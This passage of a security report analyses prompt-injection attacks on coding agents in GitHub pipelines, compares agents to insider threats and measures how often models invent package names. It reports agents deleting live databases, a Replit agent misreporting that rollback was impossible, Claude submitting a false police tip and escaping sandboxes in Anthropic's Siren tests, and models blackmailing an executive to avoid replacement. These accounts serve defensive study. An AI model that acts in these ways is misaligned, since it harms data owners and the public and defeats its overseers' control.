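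BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) describes a similar attack that Invariant Labs found more than a year before GitLost. It used GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link AI models to outside tools. A malicious issue in a public repository could make a user's agent leak data from the user's private repositories. The user had to ask the agent to look at the issues, whereas in GitLost the workflow started the agent and nobody at the organisation had to be present.

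### What the vendors accepted

| Product | Tests | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI's triage workflow | Daelman | Google fixed it within four days |
| Claude Code Security Review | Guan, in ThreatCluster | Anthropic rated the flaw critical (9.4 out of 10), blocked one command, revised its documentation and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI component for issues | Guan, in ThreatCluster | Google accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
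| GitHub Copilot coding agent | Guan, in ThreatCluster | GitHub closed the report, then reopened it and paid $500 |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Levi | GitHub had not documented the flaw when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* appeared |
| Claude Code | Meged, in eSecurity Planet | Anthropic issued several patches and assigned the flaw a number in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities |

The clearest dispute over facts concerned Copilot. GitHub first told Guan that the problem was a known issue without significant security risk, and that it could not reproduce what he had reported. Guan replied with parts of Copilot's code, which showed that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this exposure. GitHub then reopened the report, called the weakness a "previously identified architectural limitation", and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

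The disagreement is mostly about who should prevent such attacks. Anthropic told Guan that its review component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which leaves each project to keep untrusted text away from the agent. The warning is reasonable but awkward for a tool that reviews pull requests, since many pull requests on open-source projects come from strangers. Anthropic's immediate fix was also narrow. It blocked the command Guan had used to list credentials, but he pointed out that another command does the same thing.

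According to The Next Web, Noma says no code change can fix the GitLost flaw. That is plausible for the injection, because an agent that answers issues has to read them. It is less convincing for the leak, which also depended on what the agent could open and where it could post.

### Attempts by real attackers

All of these findings are demonstrations. PointGuard AI notes that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed its results. But attackers have tried related methods on real targets, including Cline.

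In late February and early March 2026, an AI agent called hackerbot-claw sent malicious issues and pull requests to open-source projects. Datadog, a monitoring and security company, found some in two of its public repositories. It says the agent was designed to target GitHub workflows, including those that use language models. Datadog also says its existing defences proved valuable and that it strengthened them afterwards. But according to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted.

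Datadog Security Labs attributes the break-ins to workflows that handled untrusted input unsafely. This fault can exist with no AI on the runner, so the campaign's success rate does not measure how weak coding agents are. The campaign does show that an attacker can automate the search for weak pipelines, so a small project can't rely on obscurity for protection.

In November 2026, rulestack, a developer account that writes about running an autonomous agent, published a second report of real attempts, *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI*. It credits the security company Radware with finding 83 issues, pull requests and comments that contained commands hidden in HTML and aimed at the pipelines of 61 repositories. The post is a second-hand source for Radware's count.

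The 61 repositories did not necessarily all run coding agents. Hidden text is useful for attacking an agent, as Guan's Copilot test showed, because a person looking at the page won't notice it. But it could also conceal a command meant for an older kind of workflow that pastes a stranger's text into a shell. The figure is evidence that people are planting hidden text in real projects, but it counts attempts, so it is weak evidence of how often the attacks succeed.

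### How many projects are exposed

The most useful number would be the share of repositories where an outsider can start an agent with access to secrets or private files, but none of the published figures measures it.

Aikido comes closest to a count. Daelman reports that PromptPwnd affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, which Aikido does not name. He does not say how many companies Aikido examined, so we can't calculate a rate. He also writes that only some of the workflows were confirmed to be exploitable, and that in some cases the attacker would first need a collaborator's permissions. The five companies are therefore best understood as having the risky pattern somewhere in their code.

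The largest study of agent permissions covers developers' own machines. UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories, each listing what a developer lets the agent do in one project without asking first. UpGuard's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) summarises the result as one in five developers allowing high-risk actions without human oversight. That figure appears to be based on the 20% of configurations that, according to TechIntelPro's *UpGuard* (2026), let the agent delete files without restriction.

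The study counted files rather than developers, and one developer may have published several. The files are meant for a single user's machine, so developers who leave them in a public repository may be less careful than most, which would make the 20% too high for developers in general. It could also be too low, because developers can grant permissions in ways these files don't record. A broad permission on a laptop also doesn't mean that a stranger can reach the agent, as an outsider can in a workflow that starts with every new issue. The study is better evidence that many developers approve a whole class of commands in advance, and some presumably do the same when they set up a pipeline.

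*We Scanned 34,266 Repos*, a report by Codacy, which sells code-checking tools, covers the instruction and settings files that projects keep for their agents. It reports gaps in these files at one in four organisations. The more serious problems were much rarer. Codacy found 71 cases in which the files could let data leak out and 21 in which they contained a password or key, or about one such secret for every 1,600 repositories scanned. A scanner's match is a good reason to check a file, but it doesn't prove that an attacker could use it.

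Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organisations had at least one GitHub workflow that was open to script injection or had a dangerous trigger. The figure covers workflows in general, not just those that use AI, and it includes organisations with only one faulty workflow among hundreds. Cline's case showed that such faults matter for agents too.

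## How far a coding agent resembles a human insider

Most of the attacks on pipeline agents worked because the agent had access that the attacker lacked. Companies have long had the same problem with employees, and some security specialists now want to treat agents as another kind of insider. Whether this helps depends on how agents go wrong, since precautions against a careless employee differ from those against a dishonest one.

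### What counts as an insider threat

*Defining Insider Threats*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. An insider threat is the possibility that this person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. A coding agent is not a person, so it falls outside the definition as written. But the comparison with software is easier because the definition includes unintentional harm.

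Security companies usually distinguish three types of insider. A malicious insider means to do harm, a careless one causes it through negligence, and a compromised one has been tricked by an outsider or has lost control of an account. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust uses this division in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). CISA's list instead separates negligence from accidents, adds employees who collude with outsiders, and has no "compromised" type. It counts opening an infected attachment in a phishing email as an accident, and CISA warns that organisations can reduce accidents but never prevent them all.

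CISA updated its guide to insider threats in September 2026. According to SecureWorld, the new material on AI covers its use to deceive employees but not agents that have their own access. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at SailPoint, would extend the term to "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise". SailPoint and BeyondTrust sell software that manages accounts and access, so a broader definition would expand their market.

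### The argument for the comparison

The case for treating a coding agent as an insider has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent holds valid credentials.
2. It acts on text that outsiders can write.
3. Its actions look like authorised work.
4. Therefore, defences against outsiders do not stop an outsider who works through the agent.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine at the company. Anthropic is not a typical employer, but in the pipeline cases much smaller projects also gave agents valuable credentials.

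The second premise holds for any agent that reads public issues or pull requests. It is weaker for an agent that works only on a company's private code, although that agent may still read web pages and package documentation written by strangers.

The third premise is only partly true. Booth says that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to distinguish malice from a mistake or a compromised account. That fits GitLost, where the agent's job was to reply to issues and it leaked a private file in a reply. But agents in pipelines often have narrower jobs than employees do, which should make odd behaviour easier to spot, such as a package install by a triage agent that has only ever labelled issues. StepSecurity caught the unauthorised Cline release partly because it had not come by the usual route, although the token was valid.

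The conclusion is therefore too broad. It applies to defences that check only who is acting, such as passwords and access tokens. But Cline had switched off a default setting that stops strangers from starting the agent. That setting is also a defence against outsiders, and it would have blocked Khan's route into the pipeline. Once a stranger's text reaches the agent, though, checking the agent's identity is of little use, and the damage depends on what the agent can do.

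### Compromised agents

The evidence is strongest for this type, since it includes the researchers' tests on GitHub workflows and probably the Cline compromise as well.

Attacking an agent can closely resemble phishing. The GitLost researchers' story about a sales executive might also have worked on a new employee. But an agent is easier to attack than an employee because the attacker can rehearse on a copy of it, as Khan did with Cline's. The attacker can also keep trying, since a triage workflow normally starts afresh with each issue. An employee who received ten versions of the same strange request would probably mention it to someone.

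However, a project can restrict an agent in ways that would make an employee's job impossible, such as using a new machine for every task, removing network access and withdrawing credentials after five minutes.

### Careless agents

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. In the best-known case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build applications by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change.

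When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked at empty query results and violated an instruction to wait for human approval. It also told him that he could not restore the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin says this was wrong and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a database to an earlier state, had worked.

The agent's confession, which many reports repeated, is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. A model generates explanations of its conduct the same way it generates any other text, and this one had just given Lemkin false information about the rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm the deletion and called it "Unacceptable".

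Masad wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, so an agent working on an unfinished version of the application could reach the live application's data. The freeze was an instruction, and apparently no technical barrier enforced it. Replit responded by starting to separate development and production databases automatically, improving its rollback system and developing a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Separating the databases is the most important of these changes, because it protects the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction again.

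The dispute over Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, is harder to settle. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that in mid-December 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, let Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the permissions of a human operator, and that AWS did not require a second person to review their changes.

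In a rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). The interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the company also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

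Amazon also denied that there had been a second outage, calling the claim that another event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder describes Amazon's position differently, reporting that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something went wrong elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon is right that the wrong permissions made the damage possible, but its rebuttal does not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. If the Financial Times report is correct, a person gave the agent too much access and the agent used it badly. Amazon now requires peer review for access to production systems, which fits this reading and is also a sensible rule for human engineers.

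Anthropic's cases come with more detail about the agent's instructions. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, the company described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
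- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

In the most widely reported case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, it used a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder to submit a tip about having seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

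The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them in October. Anthropic said it was changing its training, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

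In CISA's terms, the false tip resembles an accident, because the instructions had a gap. The Replit deletion is more like negligence, because the agent did not follow an instruction. Anthropic describes most of its cases as "persistence", meaning Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is the most worrying pattern for a build pipeline. Even without an attacker, an agent that has to repair a failed release but lacks permission for one step may find another credential on the same runner and use it.

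None of the three cases took place in a release pipeline, and they cannot show how often agents make such mistakes. Companies also have little reason to publicise the many tasks that agents complete without trouble, or the databases that human engineers delete.

### Malicious agents

According to CISA, a malicious insider acts for personal gain or because of a grievance. None of the known pipeline attacks involved an agent that turned against its owner without a prompt from an outsider. The evidence for agents as malicious insiders comes from tests.

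In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several developers in simulated companies, where they handled email and could act on what they read. In one scenario the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he changed his mind. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic says the models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and reports substantial progress since.

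Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's claim that newer models no longer behave this way. But models have also become better at recognising the scenarios. Willison quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, which says the model often stated that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore withheld the full results and did not trust them to show how the model would behave in a real situation. A model may decline to blackmail anyone in an obvious test only because it recognises the test.

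Siren, a test that Anthropic described in November 2026, is closer to the work of a coding agent. It gives a model a routine task inside a deliberately weak sandbox and leaves something useful outside it (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), describes 26 kinds of weak sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, in which the bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The prompts add pressure, such as urgency, but never tell or permit the model to leave the sandbox. A stronger sandbox surrounds the weak one so that the model can't affect real systems.

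Press reports give widely different percentages because the test separately records whether a model reaches outside the sandbox, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether it does so without reasonable grounds for thinking it was allowed.

| Behaviour | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Used credentials or files from outside | 39% of scenarios | 3.1% of scenarios |
| Used outside resources without good grounds | 25.8% | between 0.6% and 1.6% |

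The figures for any use of outside credentials or files come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figures for unjustified use come from 杨, who gives the Mythos 5.2 result only as part of a range that also covers the Claude 5.5 models. These newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, as Faisal also notes in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (2026). They have therefore improved much more at leaving the bait alone than at staying inside the sandbox.

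Such a test is good for comparing models, because each is given the same scenarios. It can also show whether a precaution works. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules in the prompt, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. But the results do not predict how often an agent will misuse a credential in a real pipeline, because Anthropic chose scenarios likely to elicit misbehavior and switched off the safeguards its products normally have. The company also does not fully know why the newer models do better.

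The low Siren figures may be too optimistic if awareness of being tested makes models more careful. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a different set of tests, Anthropic's automated behavioural audits. Signs inside the model suggested that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

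Siren also provides only weak evidence of malice. A model that borrows a credential to finish its task is still trying to do what the user asked, so even the 39% for Mythos 5 mostly indicates the kind of persistence that Anthropic saw on real websites. That persistence can have serious effects. In a UK government hacking test with safeguards off, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In a September assessment of other incidents during hacking tests, Anthropic found that Claude had never tried to hide evidence of its actions, as a malicious employee normally would.

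### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older description that may suit agents better. In 1988 Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It concerned a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into a form the computer can run. The trouble developed in four steps:

1. Users could give the compiler the name of a file in which to save debugging information.
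2. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of that file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging information.
4. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

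The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and "no way to keep them apart".

Pipeline agents that follow a stranger's instructions fit this description closely. The GitLost agent had the organisation's permission to read private files and used it to answer someone who did not have that permission. The description also applies regardless of the agent's motives, since Hardy's compiler had none when it overwrote the billing records.

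Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. Since the user had none for the billing file, the compiler could not write to it on that user's behalf. Semgrep, which sells code security tools, recommends the same approach for AI agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026). The company expects agents to create confused deputies "at superhuman rates".

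The remedy is harder to apply to a language model. Hardy's compiler could have used one capability for the statistics and another for the debugging output because separate parts of its code handled them. A model has no such separation between its owner's instructions and a stranger's text, so it can't reliably tell on whose behalf it is acting. A cruder but more practical rule is that when an agent reads a stranger's text, the whole run gets only the access the project would give that stranger. Under this rule, the GitLost agent could have read only the public repository.

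But the confused deputy describes only the compromised type of insider. The Replit agent deleted the database while working for Lemkin, its legitimate user, and no outsider had used its authority.

### Older bots, human resources and blame

Pipelines gave powerful credentials to software long before language models, so access alone doesn't make an agent a new kind of insider. Cline's nightly workflow, for example, held publishing tokens and contained no AI. An agent differs from such software in how it chooses its actions. A script can delete a database only if somebody has written the command to do it, and a colleague can read the script before it runs. An agent may write that command while it is working, by mistake or because a stranger's text led it to.

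Many of the measures companies take against insider threats also depend on the insider being human. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a research summary from the University of Nebraska at Omaha, suggests better training or procedures to reduce honest mistakes and stronger worker engagement to reduce negligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks* reports that CISA advises organisations to build teams that include legal and human resources staff. An agent has no career to lose, so the threat of dismissal or prosecution does not deter it. A project can remove an agent that misbehaves, but the replacement may share the same weakness, and thousands of other projects may be running the same model.

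Vetting has a partial equivalent for coding agents. O'Rahilly and Kaviani write that Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment. This is more thorough than most job interviews, since a company can test a model in more than a thousand scenarios. But it vets only the model, and a project's choice of tools, credentials and triggers can make a well-tested model dangerous, as Cline's did.

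For the same reason, calling an agent an insider can draw attention away from the people who set it up. GeekWire described the Kiro dispute as raising the question of "who — or what — is responsible." Saying that the agent went rogue is convenient for a company that gave it too much access, while blaming user error can be convenient for the company that sells the agent, especially if its product makes the dangerous setup easy. Hardy asked who was to blame at Tymshare and found that the compiler's code was correct when written but "became wrong" when someone gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory.

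### The controls each description recommends

| Description of the agent | What goes wrong | Controls that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised insider | An outsider steers the agent or obtains its credentials | Restrict who can start it, use short-lived credentials and watch for actions outside its normal job |
| Careless insider | The agent makes a damaging mistake during its task | Keep it away from live data, require a second person for irreversible changes and store backups beyond its reach |
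| Malicious insider | The agent works against its owner | Test the model before use, keep logs it can't alter and never let it approve its own changes |
| Confused deputy | The agent uses its owner's authority for a stranger | Limit each run to what the least trusted author of its input may do |
| Ordinary automation | Somebody configured it badly | Ship safe default settings, review permissions and make a named person responsible |

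Several of these controls overlap, but a project with little time has to choose among them. Human approval is likely to guard against carelessness better when a project requires it only for a few irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a release, than for every command. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention as the requests multiplied, though many of those requests were no doubt harmless.

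Monitoring has a different weakness because it often detects an action only after it has happened. The GitLost agent's comment was public as soon as the agent posted it. The confused deputy is therefore the more useful description of an agent that reads text from strangers, because it leads a project to remove access before anything happens. If an agent takes instructions only from staff, the main danger is the one Lemkin met, and the precautions against a careless colleague with access to the live database are a better place to start.

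## How often models invent package names

Slopsquatting relies on a model's mistakes, so the danger depends on how often the model invents package names and whether it invents the same ones again.

### Where the names come from

A language model writes a package name as it writes any other text, by adding one likely fragment after another. It can't check npm or PyPI unless it has a tool for that. This works well for popular packages, whose names appeared often in the training data. For an obscure task, the most likely name may resemble real package names but not be one itself.

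In one answer that Churilov collected, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code to set up OpenTelemetry, a monitoring toolkit, and loaded `@opentelemetry/auto` and `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. Only the second package exists. The `@opentelemetry` prefix already has an owner on npm, so an attacker could not register the invented name.

Models also build package names from parts. Park's *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, describes models that join a word for the task to a word for the kind of tool, or that invent a package using the usual prefix of a real package family. Models also take names from packages in other programming languages. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, a shorter account of the same tests, mentions an agent that listed an npm plugin as a Python package.

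*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) reports that of 76,489 invented Python names, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages and fewer than 1% came from eight other package collections combined. Only 133 had been removed from PyPI, so outdated training data explains very little. Misspelling explains only some of the rest. About 13% of the names were within two characters of a real package, but almost half were at least six characters away from one.

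Another cause is that many Python packages have two names, one for installing the package and one for the module that programs import. Beautiful Soup, a package for reading web pages, is installed as `beautifulsoup4` but imported with the line `import bs4`. A model that has seen the import line many times may put the module's name in the install command. This does no harm with Beautiful Soup, because its developer has also registered the short name, but other projects may not have done so.

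Models make a similar mistake in JavaScript. Ember, a framework for building websites, lets programs import modules such as `@ember/service`, which look like separate packages but are available only as part of Ember's main package. All five models Churilov tested treated some of these modules as separate packages.

Models select partly at random among likely fragments of text, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness they use. Spracklen and colleagues found that models invent more package names at high temperatures. At the maximum setting, 31.8% of the packages that GPT-3.5 mentioned did not exist. But the rate also rose slightly when they restricted models to the most likely fragments, so for many questions an invented name is apparently the model's most likely output.

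When asked, three of the four models tested correctly distinguished their own invented package names from real ones more than 75% of the time. All 16 models in the main study invented names more often, by about 10% on average, when a question concerned a topic or package that had become popular within the previous year.

### The 2024 baseline

The study by Spracklen and colleagues is the usual source for how often models invent package names. They chose 16 models that ranked highly for coding in January 2024. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, and the other 13 were free to download. Half of the prompts were real questions from Stack Overflow. For the other half, the researchers had a model turn descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks. Fourteen models answered 19,200 prompts in Python and as many in JavaScript, and two models specialised in Python answered only the Python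 set, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

Package names were hard to find in those samples because import statements name modules rather than packages, and only 7% of the output contained an install command. The researchers therefore asked each model which packages each sample needed and, separately, which packages would be useful for the original task. They compared the answers with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024.

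The models mentioned 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

The combined figure, 19.7%, is the one people quote most. It is the share of package references that were invented, not the share of AI-written programs that contain an invented package. It also comes mostly from open models that were modest even by the standards of 2024. The study is by Spracklen and colleagues, who come from three American universities, not by Aikido. Their paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security, an academic conference, in August 2025.

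The method could have made the measured rates too high or too low. Asking a model which packages "would be useful" can lead it to list more than its code needs, and the extra names are probably invented more often. But the researchers would have counted an invented name as real if an attacker had already registered it by January 2024, so they call their rates a lower bound.

Measured rates depend heavily on how researchers question the models and count the results. Bar Lanyado's earlier tests found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% and 4.05% for the same models.

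### Why repetition matters more than the rate

Slopsquatting works only when a model repeats the same invented package name. A model that rarely errs but always gives the same wrong name in answer to one common question is therefore a much better target than one that invents a different name every time.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The model gave the same name more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% in which it gave the name all ten times. In 39% of cases it never gave the name again. Invented names therefore seem to be of two fairly distinct kinds, accidents and stable mistakes, and anyone can tell them apart by repeating the prompt a few times.

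The 43% may somewhat overstate how consistently invented names recur in ordinary use. In the main experiment, the open models answered the questions about packages at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. If the researchers kept that setting for the repetition test, it caused some of the repetition. They also repeated each prompt word for word, whereas two developers with the same problem will describe it differently.

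For 81% of the invented package names, only one of the 16 models produced the name, even though several of the models belonged to the same family. An attacker who registered one of these names could expect to reach only that model's users, even if the model repeated it consistently.

### Five models from 2026

Churilov, an independent researcher who paid for most of the work himself, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Each model answered nearly 40,000 prompts once, giving 199,840 answers in total. The rates below are from the fourth version of his paper (November 2026).

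His check was stricter than comparing names with a saved list. He looked each one up on the live registry by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as missing only if all four checks failed to find it. He also compared each existing package's creation date with the date of the model's answer. A package created after the answer still counts as invented.

Churilov reports two rates. The mention-level rate, which Spracklen and colleagues also used, is the share of package references that are invented. The generation-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one invented package, which is closer to what a developer would notice.

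| Model | Mention-level rate | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Generation-level rate | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

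GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. An answer without code can't contain an invented package. Excluding those answers raises its per-answer rate from 2.15% to about 3.1%, in the middle of the group.

Small models usually invent more package names than large ones from the same company, but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Churilov earlier attributed this partly to a reasoning mode, then found that he had not switched it on for either model. He now offers no firm explanation.

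Churilov concludes that the best models of 2026 match the commercial models of 2024. That seems fair overall, but one of his comparisons is slightly off. He compares his lowest rate, 3.63%, with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, which the earlier paper's tables give for Python alone. His own Python rates, 4.38% to 5.95%, show no sign of improvement over the 3.59% to 5.76% for OpenAI's three models in 2024.

In 2024, the average rate of invented package names across all models was higher for JavaScript (21.3%) than for Python (15.8%). In 2026, the rate was higher for Python in every model, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The gap is wider when measured per answer, with an invented package in 3.9% to 5.9% of Python answers and 0.6% to 1.1% of JavaScript answers. Churilov suggests that models have learned npm's simpler naming conventions better than Python's mixture of hyphens, underscores and differing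 module names.

Some of the change may come from the method. Spracklen and colleagues asked the models to list packages, while Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements in the code. He corrected for modules whose names differ from their package's, using a list of about 1,157 known cases. Rarer cases still count as inventions, which raises the Python rates. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since removing the known cases did not close it.

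The rate also varied with the type of question. Across the five models, invented names made up 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions in answers to Stack Overflow questions, compared with 4.8% to 5.4% for tasks that a model had written from package descriptions. The model-written tasks often concern specialised packages, while the Stack Overflow questions were among the most popular on the site.

### The names that all five models invent

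Churilov found 2,282 distinct invented names. The earlier study found 205,474, but it used more models and collected many more package references. All five models in Churilov's study invented 104 of the 2,282 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm.

These 104 names make up less than 5% of the distinct names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. They came up an average of 26 times each, compared with fewer than twice for the other 2,178 names. Since every model answered each prompt only once, most of the repeats must have come from different questions or different models. This is better evidence of stability than asking one model the same question ten times, because the names recur even when the wording changes.

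Most invented names still come from a single model, as was found in 2024, but the shared names make that result less reassuring. An attacker would want the shared names because registering one could reach users of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models at once. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the largest overlap, sharing 344 of the 1,005 names that one or both invented. For a typical pair of models, the overlap was about a fifth.

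Churilov suggests that the companies train their models on many of the same tutorials and forum posts, which may call a package by its module name or an informal name. If so, no company can remove the shared names by itself, although it could train its own model to avoid them.

An outsider cannot register all 104 names, because four use Ember's reserved prefix and PyPI blocks some others. When Churilov showed an earlier, longer list to PyPI's security staff and the security company Socket, they judged that 41 of the PyPI names and 12 of the npm names could be registered. He has not repeated the estimate for the corrected list. A few invented names were registered in the months after his tests.

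### Why the earlier figures fell

Many articles cite figures from the first three versions of Churilov's paper: 127 shared names and rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. The fourth version replaces these with lower figures. The figures fell because Churilov changed how invented names were identified. Both sets are based on the same model answers from April 2026.

The earlier versions compared names with lists from 2025, so they counted some packages as invented only because the packages were newer than the lists. They also counted correct import statements as errors when the module and the package had different names, which was the largest mistake for every model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Churilov removed 296 mentions from the count of invented names, reducing it from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the mentions removed, 189 were correct imports, 51 referred to packages that had existed when the model named them, 44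 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, and one was a variant spelling of a real package. He could not settle the other 11. The rates for all five models dropped by roughly a fifth.

Churilov also could not reproduce the figure of 127. When he applied the old method to his stored data, he got 139 shared names. Of these, 26 were correct imports, five belonged to packages that had already existed, one was an error in extracting the name, and three remained uncertain. Excluding all of these leaves 104. He could not reproduce the old rates exactly either, but the difference was tiny.

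Such corrections make the new figures more credible, partly because Churilov wrote down his plan before the live checks and published a list of everything that changed. They are also a reason to be careful with other counts in this field, since a single decision can change the result substantially. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the average Python rate across eight models was 24.7% when the researchers allowed for modules that come with the language, and 32.3% when they did not.

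### What the 2026 figures leave out

Churilov reused the prompts from the earlier study to compare the results directly. But those prompts have been public since January 2025, and the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make the measured rates of invented names too low. He did not write new prompts to check this. The prompts also date from 2023 or earlier, so they don't cover later tools, on which models might do worse.

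The choice of models also limits the findings. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and DeepSeek may have replaced its model during or soon after the test. The test did not include the flagship models of late 2026. They may invent fewer names, but this needs testing, because two years of progress in coding did not clearly reduce invented names in Python.

Smaller open models are missing too, and they still invent package names at the high rates seen in 2024. The August 2026 study of eight models, some of them very small, found an average rate of 24.7%. The smallest Qwen model in that study mentioned more than 100,000 packages, and nearly half did not exist. The DeepSeek V3.2 results show that the best open models have caught up with commercial ones, but don't show that any model a developer can run on a laptop is as safe.

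Python and JavaScript are the only languages in both main studies. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines invented package names in Rust, where packages are called crates.

The most important omission is search. Churilov notes that agents able to retrieve information might not invent names at all.

### Agents that can look a name up

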